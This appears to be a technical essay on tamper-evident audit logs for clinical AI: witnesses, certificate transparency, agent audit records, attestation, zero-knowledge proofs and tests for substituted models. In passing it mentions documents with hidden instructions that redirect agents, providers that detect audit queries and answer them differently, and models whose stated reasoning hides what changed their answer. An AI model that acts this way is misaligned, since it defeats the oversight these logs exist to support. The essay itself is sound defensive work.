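A witness that has signed the history with the threshold change will refuse to sign the one without it. Readers therefore never accept the second history, whereas gossip would only have exposed it afterwards. The witness stores one root per log and never sees an entry, so it learns nothing about patients but also can't judge whether an entry is true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* leaves that job to auditors and monitors, which are people or programs that read the entries.

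In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added a witnessed log to a public directory of encryption keys. The log, its proofs and the witnessing took fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the countersignatures added less than a second to each update. A log-keeper can hide recent entries by serving a genuine but old root, but a monitor that checks the times on the countersignatures will detect this.

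Readers can prevent a split view by requiring enough witness signatures that any two accepted roots share an honest signer, who would not sign conflicting histories. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, any two accepted roots have at least 2q − n signers in common. *Cambium* (2026), a design for shared digital infrastructure, applies this to groups of 16 with a quorum of 11, so two conflicting certificates identify at least six members who signed both. For a health service with seven witnesses and a quorum of five, the overlap is at least three. If at most two of the seven are dishonest, at least one of those three is honest.

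Small quorums give less protection. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so two quorums may share only one witness. If that witness is dishonest, it could sign both histories while each honest witness saw only one. Ordinary readers can accept fewer signatures if monitors require more. In Valsorda's example, readers require three of ten signatures and monitors require eight of ten. The two sets of signatures must then overlap, but they may share only one witness. Larger quorums make stalls more likely, since a log that needs five of seven signatures stops when three witnesses are offline.

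### Backdating a whole log

Witnesses also make it hard for a vendor to invent a log after the event, provided they were countersigning the vendor's log beforehand. If the vendor first contacts a witness in the week after the collapse, no countersignature from the time supports the dates on its older entries.

Trusted timestamps are a simpler protection, and the log-keeper may already be collecting them to keep old signatures checkable. A timestamp proves that a root existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The vendor could have prepared two release logs, one with a notice to the hospital and one without, and had both timestamped on the day of the threshold change. The timestamping service would have signed both, because it doesn't compare a root with earlier ones. After the collapse, the vendor could have produced whichever log suited it.

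A witness does compare them. *Updates in witness ecosystem*, a set of IETF slides (2024), lists timestamping among the guarantees a witness can give, so one party could both compare and timestamp them. The hospital's contract should still name the log and its public key, or the vendor could register two logs with the same witness. Publishing the root in a newspaper, as Crosby and Wallach suggested, also guards against both kinds of fraud, because every reader sees the same root on the same day.

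### What public logs caught on the web

The best evidence that outsiders do catch problems this way comes from web security. Browsers rely on organisations called certificate authorities to sign certificates confirming that a key belongs to a particular website. Any authority that the browser trusts can vouch for any site, so one careless or compromised authority puts everyone at risk. In 2011 intruders used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, in which several independent organisations run public Merkle-tree logs of certificates.

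An authority submits each new certificate to the logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Many browsers reject a certificate without promises from at least two logs. Website owners, or services acting for them, search the logs for certificates that the owners did not request. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate is much less useful if it is kept out of the logs.

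On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version an authority signs for logging. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the public logs, where Chrome had required certificates of this type to appear since January. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google staff then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found 164 more for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

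In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and found about 270 suspicious ones from several authorities. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner. Symantec explained in *Issue T*, its account of the affair, that its software had flagged these certificates correctly but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the flags. CrossCert's audit logs had recorded the overrides. Conventional audits had missed the certificates because CrossCert issued them all either years before the audited period or after it. Symantec also found that the latest audit had left out some of the authorities CrossCert could issue from, for budget reasons, and that the auditor's report didn't mention this.

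Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists more than a dozen further problems and describes a joint decision by several browser makers to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable under which Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October. Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The logs supplied the evidence, but the penalty worked because browser makers could shut Symantec out of the market.

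Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a later, less encouraging case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, a widely used internet address that Cloudflare operates. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare sells a service that watches these logs, but its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and the company had too many names to watch for staff to keep up with the other alerts. It also misrouted two private warnings before its team noticed Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) on a public mailing list. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it called the detection "a lucky one" because most software that uses such certificates doesn't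 require logging, so Fina could have skipped it.

A hospital can copy some of this. The vendor's release log contains no patient data, so the vendor could publish it and let any hospital or researcher look for threshold changes. The log of scores and screen views must stay private, so far fewer people can find problems in it. Someone has to be responsible for checking each log.

### When one side denies a message

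The vendor and the hospital may also disagree about whether the vendor sent a notice. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of everything it sends and receives. Other computers can request this log and replay it through a reference copy of the software to check whether the first computer behaved correctly.

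PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects a correctly working computer, the others will eventually detect it and can tie it to the faulty computer with evidence that its owner cannot refute. It also guarantees that the owner of a correctly working computer can always rebut a false accusation against it. A vendor that sent the notice would therefore hold the hospital's signed acknowledgement, which it would lack if it had invented the notice afterwards. Replaying works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. Some AI models don't, but the rule that compares a score with a threshold does, so an investigator could confirm that a score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.40 should produce no alert.

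A missing acknowledgement is harder to judge, because the hospital may be ignoring the notice or the network may have lost it. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore treat a computer as exposed only when there is proof of misbehaviour, and as suspected when it fails to acknowledge a message. The suspicion is lifted if the computer acknowledges the message later. *Vigil* (2026) measured this problem in a network of 46 computers, 15 of them dishonest. With the most lenient standard of proof, the system convicted all 15 but also 10 honest ones. A stricter standard cleared the honest computers, but one that was too strict cleared the dishonest ones as well.

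PeerReview can't detect a false input from the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and a wrong temperature typed in by a nurse would also go undetected. PeerReview also can't expose a message between two colluding parties if neither reveals it and it changes nothing that others can observe. If the system must detect every fault, message traffic grows with the square of the number of computers. This limits the system to a few hundred computers, which would be enough for one vendor and its hospitals.

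### Entries that nobody wrote

People can notice a missing entry only if they have some reason to expect it. If the software numbers every score in sequence, a jump from 4,411 to 4,413 shows that an entry is missing. A signed closing entry at midnight with the day's total prevents anyone from removing the day's last entries unnoticed. Neither method helps if the software never gave the event a number.

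An auditor can detect missing entries by comparing the log with a count based on outside records. If the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, a full ward of 20 patients should produce 1,920 scores a day, whether or not any score triggers an alert. The auditor can take the number of patients from the admissions records, which other departments keep for other purposes.

When the hospital logs a score, it can send the patient a signed receipt containing the entry's hash and number. The patient's phone, or later the family's lawyer, can then ask for an inclusion proof. If the hospital can't supply one, the signed receipt is evidence that the entry should exist. The 2015 work on gossip noted that reporting a missing web certificate creates a privacy problem. A medical receipt is also sensitive, because it would reveal at least that someone had been a patient, but the patient could show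 it to a regulator in confidence. The hospital should have to give a receipt to every patient the model scores, because otherwise a patient who received none would have no reason to complain.

The chance that patients will catch omissions depends on how many there are. Suppose the hospital leaves out m entries, each about a different patient, and each patient independently checks with probability p. One omission escapes with probability 1 − p, and all m escape with probability (1 − p)^m, so:

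```
P(at least one caught) = 1 - (1 - p)^m
```

If 1% of patients check their entries, the chance that they catch at least one omission is 1% when one entry is missing, just under 10% for ten, about 63% for 100 and about 95% for 300. Checks by patients therefore deter routine omission well, but they give little protection to a single sepsis patient whose entry somebody wants to hide.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. Patients who are dead, unconscious or unable to use the hospital's app won't check, and a dishonest keeper can choose to leave out their entries. Checks may also come all at once, for instance after a news story. In an extreme case, one patients' group checks for all 100 people or for none, and the chance that it checks is 1%. Each omission still has a 1% chance of being checked, but the chance of catching at least one falls from 63% to 1%. An auditor can restore independence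 by drawing names at random from the admissions list and checking those patients' entries. Patients who were harmed are more likely to check, which helps in the cases that matter most.

Making the software wait until the log has accepted an entry before acting on it is safer than depending on later checks. Browsers similarly reject a certificate without proof of logging. The sepsis software on the ward could reject any new threshold that arrives without an inclusion proof from the vendor's witnessed log, so a change through an unlogged settings page would have no effect. Likewise, the screen could show a score only once the log has issued a receipt for it. This protection requires the hospital to know that the software on the ward enforces the rule. A broken log could also hold up care, so the hospital needs an emergency mode that shows scores anyway, queues the entries, and records each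 use for later review.

### When a record counts as saved

If the software waits for a receipt, the receipt has to mean that the entry will survive a crash. Beshane built the prototype described earlier, RuntimeGuard-AI, around this requirement. For each request to an AI system, the prototype applies a guard rule, gives the decision the next sequence number and writes a record containing hashes instead of the request text. It then returns a signed receipt that identifies the record and states whether the record is durable, meaning the operating system has confirmed that the data is on disk.

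The operator chooses whether to wait for that confirmation. A receipt issued without waiting indicates that the record may still be lost. Applying the rule alone took about 0.001 milliseconds, and adding a signed record without waiting brought the total to 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk took about 4 milliseconds with a single worker, less than in the busier tests described earlier. With four workers, the slowest 1% of requests took about 30 milliseconds or more.

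Beshane also tested how the prototype handles damaged records and repeated requests:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A crash leaves the last record half written | Removes the incomplete record and continues |
| A complete record is corrupt | Refuses to open the log |
| A sequence number is missing | Refuses to open the log |
| The same request arrives twice | Returns the original decision and receipt, without a second record |
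| A request reuses an old identifier with different content | Rejects the request |

Removing a half-written record is safe in the modes that wait, because the program has not yet received a receipt for it. If a write fails while the system is running, RuntimeGuard-AI stops instead of skipping a number. Reopening and sorting a log of 100,000 records took just under a second. These tests imitate crash damage. The outcome of a real power cut would also depend on whether the disk had actually saved the data it reported as saved.

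An operator can defeat all these checks by restoring the whole log from an older backup, which is complete and valid up to the time it was made. Beshane's design does not cover this case. A witness would detect the restoration because the last root it signed covers more entries than the restored log contains. A patient with a receipt for one of the lost entries would also detect it.

### Blockchains or a few named witnesses

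A blockchain is a log that many computers keep jointly, using a protocol to agree on each new group of entries. Its advocates in clinical AI propose leaving scans and notes in the hospital's storage and putting hashes, access events and consent rules on a shared ledger. Hospitals, vendors and regulators would then see the same record, and no single organisation could rewrite it. The ledger's software could also refuse access that a patient's consent doesn't cover. This is attractive where several organisations need to change a record and none trusts another to run it.

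If a developer falsely notes that a threshold was "tested on past patients", storing the note on a blockchain doesn't make it true. *The Treasury Proof Ledger* (2025), a framework for auditing companies that hold bitcoin, includes a proof of this limit. If one party controls every source of input, it can make all the checks succeed even when the company's real position differs by any amount from the published one.

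Validators, the computers that approve new entries, can also leave things out. *SoK* (2026), a review of the widely used Tendermint protocol, describes one way to detect this. Validators sign a reply to every vote they receive. A group that is censoring others withholds its replies, so all the honest validators find replies missing from the same validators. Such checks can add a lot of network traffic. In the *Vigil* experiments, identifying silent computers in a network of 501 took 2.16 gigabytes of traffic per round, about 31.5 times as much as Tendermint alone.

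Someone also has to govern a shared ledger, deciding who may join, who approves software updates, who pays, and what happens when a court orders a correction. A ledger run by seven known hospitals and agencies resembles a group of seven witnesses, except that every member must process every entry, while a witness keeps only the latest root of each log. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page reports a load test of one witness with 50,000 logs. To show only that nobody rewrote a vendor's or hospital's log, a few named witnesses will do the job with less work. A public blockchain may still be useful as a modern version of the newspaper, with one root published there each day.

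Possible witnesses in health care include regulators, universities, patient organisations, insurers and other hospitals. They should have different interests. The hospital's liability insurer pays if the hospital loses in court, so it may want the same entries to disappear as the hospital does, while the vendor's insurer has reason to want them kept. A regulator may be reluctant to expose a product it approved. Patient organisations have a strong motive to be honest but little money for servers, which is one reason to keep the witness's job small. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a similar mix for robot fleets, in which the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same root.

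A health service can't yet simply rent this infrastructure. Transparency.dev describes 15 dedicated witness devices held by custodians, but counts them as a single source of reputation because one team at Google runs the network. Google warns users not to rely on its development witnesses, and IPng's production witness is still under construction.

If enough witnesses collude with the vendor, they can sign both of its conflicting histories so that each is accepted. They can't forge a patient's receipt or change a root that somebody else has saved, and every conflicting root they sign is lasting evidence against them. Two histories that have split can never rejoin, so the hospital and the regulator can discover the fraud long afterwards by comparing their roots. A monthly email between them would be enough. With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, the signatures would identify the vendor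 and at least three witnesses who had signed both versions.

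## Recording what the model did

Witnesses and receipts protect whatever the software writes into the log, however little that is. An entry reading "sepsis model, score 0.31" would pass every check described so far, but an investigator could not tell from it which model produced the score, what data the model used, or why no alert followed.

### The entry for 02:14

The hospital's log needs one decision entry for every score, whether or not the score triggers an alert. For the sepsis patient, the entry could hold these fields:

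| Field | Content at 02:14 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | The next number in the ward's series | Is a neighbouring entry missing? |
| Time | When the software computed the score and when it displayed it | Was the score available before the doctor looked? |
| Input | A commitment to the vital signs and test results used | What data did the model have? |
| Model version | A hash of the file holding the model's learned numbers | Which model computed the score? |
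| Configuration version | A hash of the settings and the data-preparation code | How did the software turn the patient's chart into model input? |
| Threshold | 0.40, with the number of the vendor release that set it | Which rule decided whether to alert? |
| Retrieved documents | None | Did any outside text influence the output? |
| Output | Score 0.31, no alert | What did the software compute and do? |
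| Screen | The layout version, with the score in plain text and no warning | What could staff have seen? |

A commitment is a value that fixes data without revealing it. The software joins the patient's measurements to a long random number and hashes the result. If it hashed the measurements alone, anyone who saw the hash could discover a heart rate by hashing every plausible one. The hospital keeps the measurements and the random number in its own storage. In a dispute, it gives both to an expert, who recomputes the hash.

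The hospital has to keep a copy of the measurements as they stood at 02:14, because laboratories correct results and nurses amend charts. A link to the patient's chart would show the expert the corrected values. The hospital also has to record when staff took each measurement and when it reached the software. The result of a blood sample drawn at 01:45 may not arrive until 02:40, too late for this score.

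The stored copy should mark any value that the software filled in. Many clinical models need a complete set of inputs, so the software replaces a missing blood test result with a typical one. An untested patient can then get the same score as one whose result was normal.

A hash identifies a model file more reliably than a version name such as "2.3", since a vendor can ship a changed file under the old name. The data-preparation code needs its own hash because a mistake there, such as passing a temperature in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius, would ruin the score even if the model hadn't changed.

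The vendor's release log should already contain the threshold, but copying it into every entry gives the hospital its own evidence. If the ward software records the value it actually uses, the hospital's entries would show 0.30 until nine days before the collapse and 0.40 from then on, even if the vendor had logged nothing. At a kilobyte per entry, a hospital that scores 1,000 patients every 15 minutes would add only about 100 megabytes of data a day.

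The sepsis model computes a number from measurements, so its field for retrieved documents is empty. The field matters for a language model that looks up guidelines before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a clinical assistant that would search a curated library, answer only from the passages it found, and cite a source for each claim. The log would also cover updates to the library, so an auditor could see which guidance was current on a given night.

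In a worked example, a doctor asks which fluids to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The assistant reads a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg from the chart and retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline. The assistant then recommends 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and shows that the guideline grades this as a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The hospital stores the clinical data, and a hash of the log entry goes onto a ledger shared by authorised institutions.

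Each entry in this design has eight fields: time, user, session, query, hashed patient data, identifiers of the retrieved documents, the "inference chain" of passages and intermediate steps behind each claim, and an identifier for the answer. It doesn't record the model version, the configuration or any threshold, so an investigator could see which guideline the assistant had cited but not whether the vendor had changed the model the week before.

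Such assistants sometimes cite a passage that does not support the claim, so Alu and Oluwadare propose discarding passages with low relevance scores, searching by more than one method, and having a second AI program check each claim against its source. The log should then keep the second program's verdicts too. They expect the ledger to add less than a second, but they have not built the system or tested this. They plan to test the system on medical question sets and then with 50 to 60 clinicians.

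### What agents add

A log with one entry per answer would omit most of what an AI agent does. If the hospital adds an agent that orders blood tests at a doctor's request, its log needs to record every call the agent makes to another program, with the parameters, the result and the permission the agent was using at the time. The log should also show any plans the agent considered and dropped, and what it had just read, because a document can contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent.

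Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the IETF, divide these events into four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | A doctor asks the agent for sepsis blood tests |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permission and the event that caused it | The doctor approves ordering tests as well as reading results |
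| Delegation | Authority passed to another agent, with its limits and expiry | A second agent may book the sample collection for the next 30 minutes |
| Action | An operation on another system, recorded where it took effect | The laboratory system receives the order |

Each record has an identifier for the whole task and another for the event that led to the recorded one, so an auditor can work back from the laboratory order to the doctor's request. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight, has the request handled by three organisations' agents, and ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of them was at fault.

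In this design the laboratory system writes the action record from what it received, since an agent that records its own actions could leave some out. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if that system refuses to record, or if everyone involved colludes.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, specifies the fields in more detail. Each tool call is logged with the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, and each response with a hash of the result. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so the hospital must keep them elsewhere to check them against the hashes.

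Every record in Sharif's format also shows whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A refusal recorded after the action is not evidence that anything stopped the agent. For high-risk systems, the draft requires one record for the authorisation before the action and another for the result whenever an agent changes something outside itself. The agent's software version is compulsory, but the identifier of the underlying language model and the general hashes of input and output are optional. A hospital that adopted the format would do well to make all three compulsory. Both drafts are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

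### Reconstructing a decision and replaying it

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator uses the records to establish what went in, which versions ran and what came out. To replay it, the investigator runs the same software on the same inputs and compares the new output with the logged one. Alu and Oluwadare use the word "replay" for a reconstruction, in which a regulator could read the audit record to see what the assistant retrieved and how it combined that information.

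A replay can show that the named model does not produce the logged output. The rule that compares a score with a threshold replays exactly, as noted in the discussion of PeerReview, but the model that produces the score may not.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, which makes the output hard to reproduce. The log therefore needs to include the seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices) and the settings that govern the draw.

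Even without random draws, computer arithmetic can make a model's output differ between runs. Processors round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together. The totals usually differ only in the last digits, but in a language model that can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed choice alters everything after it.

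Du and Chen obtained exact replays only with fixed model weights, tool versions and seeds, and with requests running one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Concurrent requests broke the match even in serving modes designed to give the same result for any number of requests. A busy hospital service is therefore unlikely to meet the conditions for an exact match. For models on another company's servers, Du and Chen instead repeat the replay and report a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the replayed actions follow the recorded ones.

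The assistant's sources and the hospital's access to the model can also change. A guideline that the assistant retrieved in March may have a new edition by June, so the log-keeper has to store the passage itself. If a vendor withdraws an old model, a hospital that used it only over the internet can no longer run it. The purchase contract could require the vendor to deposit each released version, including its code and settings, with an independent custodian.

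Replay is easier for the sepsis model than for a chatbot because the sepsis model makes no random draws and outputs a single number. The parties should still agree on a tolerance beforehand. If the logged score is 0.31, a replayed score of 0.3100001 would support the log and 0.52 would contradict it. A harder problem is getting the expert access to both the vendor's model and the patient's data, whose owners are reluctant to share them. Attestation, cryptographic proofs and statistical tests can each reduce what the expert needs to see.

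### Attestation with a public log of software

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how an AI service might run a different model from the one it advertises, intentionally or not. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a copy with less precise numbers, a retrained variant or another company's product. A hospital could also run the wrong model because an update failed on one of its servers.

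An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. It could support the 02:14 entry as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and that software hashes the model file.
2. A checker sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number with a key that the chip maker has certified.
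4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved release.
5. The software creates its own signing key, which the attestation covers, and signs each decision entry with it.

The comparison in step 4 needs a trustworthy list of releases. Apple built one for Private Cloud Compute, the service it introduced in 2024 to run AI requests too large for a phone. Apple publishes the software for every production release and enters its hash in an append-only log. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. To run a version that kept users' data, Apple would have to publish that version where outside researchers could find it. Meta adopted a similar design in 2025 for WhatsApp's Private Processing, with a third party holding the log of hashes. The sepsis vendor's witnessed release log could serve the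 same purpose.

Attestation adds a modest amount of running time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) collected published measurements for two older image models with roughly 60 and 140 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Running them in a protected area of the processor took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as normal. The early chips used in those measurements protected at most 256 megabytes of memory. Newer hardware has largely removed that limit, and the Apple and Meta services run language models.

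The checker must still trust the chip maker, its keys and its firmware, and somebody has to examine the published software for flaws. The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from Intel's protected environment, and forged attestations. Intel and AMD don't design these features to resist people who can open the machine. In the sepsis case, the hospital or the vendor owns the machine and may be the party under suspicion. Attestation is therefore more convincing when a third party with no stake in the dispute runs the server.

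### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement would be that the model behind one commitment outputs 0.31 when given the patient data behind another. The checker sees neither the model nor the data, but whoever computes the proof needs both.

The vendor first publishes a commitment to its model. It rewrites the model as a fixed sequence of integer additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for other functions. The prover runs this version and commits to every intermediate value. The software then encodes these values in polynomials and tests the polynomials at random points, because checking every value would take as long as running the model.

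The test works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the prover falsifies one value, its polynomial differs from the correct one, and the two will almost certainly disagree at a random point. Solberg draws the points from about 2^124 numbers. For a polynomial of degree 100, a falsified value would pass with a probability below 1 in 10^35.

Numbers in Solberg's system, Sable, wrap around at 2,130,706,433, as hours do at twelve, so a total that was wrong by exactly that amount would pass as correct. Solberg prevents this by proving an upper limit for every intermediate quantity.

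Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework called ZKMLOps that organises such proofs into an audit. Its setup step hashes the compiled model together with its weights and lookup tables, and every later proof refers to that hash. A Merkle tree holds the inputs that the auditor has approved. The prover then sends the auditor a proof and the key needed to check it. In their example, a bank proves, without disclosing its approved credit-risk model, that the model produced certain scores. The auditor still has to judge whether the approved model complies with the law. The researchers tested only proofs of a model's output, and describe proofs about other parts of the process, such as training data, as future work.

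They measured their proofs on a desktop computer. Other groups have proved language models that are thousands of times larger:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps | Income classifier, 110 parameters | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 21 to 33 KB | 0.16 to 0.33 s |
| ZKMLOps | Credit-risk network, 7,800 parameters | 0.74 s | 21 KB | 0.15 s |
| ZKMLOps | Image models, 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters | about 7.8 s | not given | not given |
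| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |

A token is a word or part of a word. The image models all took about the same time because the software padded them all to the same size. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which uses zkLLM as a baseline for a faster method. That method commits to all the model's intermediate values but opens only those along selected paths through the network. For the same Llama model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. However, the proof contains some of the model's weights, and the checker sees only part of the computation.

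*NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time, with proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer. Its measurements of complete layers cover only sizes well below that of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and its figures for GPT-2 are projections.

Sable's proofs are exact but not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The integer version of the model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so a hospital would have to validate the integer version and use it on the ward.

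Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, and proves blocks of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens a second on one processor. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, and it does not check random sampling. A reply that the provider cut short would also pass as complete.

Proving time is not a major obstacle for a small sepsis model. If each score took 0.74 seconds to prove, as with the credit-risk network, proving all 96,000 of the hospital's daily scores would take one desktop computer nearly 20 hours. The hospital could also request proofs only for disputed cases and a random sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that proving one in every thousand outputs of the income classifier reduced the average proving time to about 1.5 milliseconds per output.

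A vendor could commit to the approved model and run a different one on the ward, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, and suggest closing it with attestation or a hash chain of every input and output. The 02:14 entry would close much of the gap, because the hospital logged its commitment to the input and the score of 0.31 before anyone knew that they would matter. If a substitute model had returned 0.31 where the approved one gives 0.52, the vendor could not produce a valid proof for the logged score. The screen might still have displayed something other than the logged score.

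The integer rewriting can introduce a relative error of up to 0.001. For a score of 0.31, that is about 0.0003, which is too small to change the result at a threshold of 0.30 or 0.40. At a threshold of 0.40, however, the error could reverse the result for a patient with a score of 0.3999.

Most known attacks on these proofs exploit how people build and set them up. A programmer who forgets one equation may let a false output pass. The two proof systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues used begin with a ceremony that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. In 2025 the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a common type of system if the cheater can design the computation being proved. An auditor should therefore inspect the vendor's rewritten model or have someone independent do it.

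A large quantum computer could also forge proofs from both proof systems in ZKMLOps. This risk is considered acceptable in the bank example because the audits stay relevant for only five to ten years. Medical records have to last much longer, so they need proofs that rely only on hash functions. These proofs tend to be larger.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

An auditor who can only send questions to a service can still look for a substitute in its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ, because they choose their own settings for randomness and add their own hidden instructions. The test allows for this in three steps:

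1. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it, compared with a typical answer of its own.
2. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which governs how random the word choices are, until the answers as a group are about as surprising as expected.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still lie more than three standard deviations above normal. If there are more than honest configurations would produce, the service fails.

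An audit of 200 questions cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When the researchers mixed in answers from other models at a rate of 10%, the test flagged the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, with a median of 99%.

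The test performed worst when a predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced the claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B. With ordinary user settings and answers from the developer's own platform, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This case matters to hospitals because a server that missed an update would still be running the previous release.

To check which model a service runs by sending it test questions, an auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which a medical vendor may not share. A provider that recognises the test questions can answer them with the claimed model and use a cheaper one for everybody else. Even if the service fails the audit, the result is only a probability about the service as a whole, and can't show which model answered a particular patient's question.

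The model's internal values give a more direct test. Solberg describes a method called TOPLOC, in which the provider logs hashes of features of those values as the model runs. Someone with a copy of the model can later repeat the computation and check whether the features roughly match the log. This ties the evidence to a particular answer.

Because the sepsis model outputs a number, the hospital could use a simpler check. Every night it could send a few hundred stored test records through the live service and compare the scores with those from its acceptance tests. A difference larger than rounding error would show that the model or the data preparation had changed. If some test records scored between 0.30 and 0.40, the missing alerts would also have revealed the new threshold on the first night. To guard against a dishonest vendor, the test records would have to look like those of real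 patients, so that the vendor couldn't single them out.

### What a model's stated reasoning is worth as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a hospital should log that reasoning. It is part of what influenced any doctor who read it. It may also show that the assistant misread a laboratory value or relied on an outdated guideline, which an investigator could then check. Under Sharif's draft, the log may hold a hash of the reasoning but never the text, so the hospital would have to store the text separately.

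The explanation is also output from the model, which may have reached its answer another way. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer that a hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In most cases, a reader of the log would have found a plausible argument with no reference to the hint that had changed the answer. Both models are old by now, and the rates for current ones may differ.

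*Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that examine tissue slides by zooming in on one region after another. An agent's sequence of steps can be easier to inspect than a single prediction. But Lu and colleagues caution that the sequence does not guarantee a faithful account of how the agent reached its result, because an explanation written afterwards may misrepresent the computation. For example, a log could accurately record that the agent zoomed in on a suspicious area, even though the diagnosis depended on something else in the image.

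Changing the input gives better evidence of what caused an output. If an assistant's stated reason for recommending fluids is low blood pressure, an expert can replay the case with normal pressure and everything else unchanged. With a language model, the expert should run both versions many times, because the answers vary even when the input is the same. If the model recommends fluids just as often at normal pressure, the stated reason did not produce the recommendation.

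## Recording what clinicians did

The decision entry for 02:14 records what the software did. The hospital's log shows that the doctor opened a screen six minutes later and viewed it for four seconds. Hospitals logged events like this long before they bought any AI, because electronic health record systems log almost everything staff do in a patient's file, such as opening the chart, checking a laboratory result, placing an order or writing a note. *How are medical students using the Electronic Health Record (EHR)?* analysed a year of these logs from one teaching hospital. The logs contained 6.2 million events, or about 1,300 per person per day.

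### Rules and formats for health-record logs

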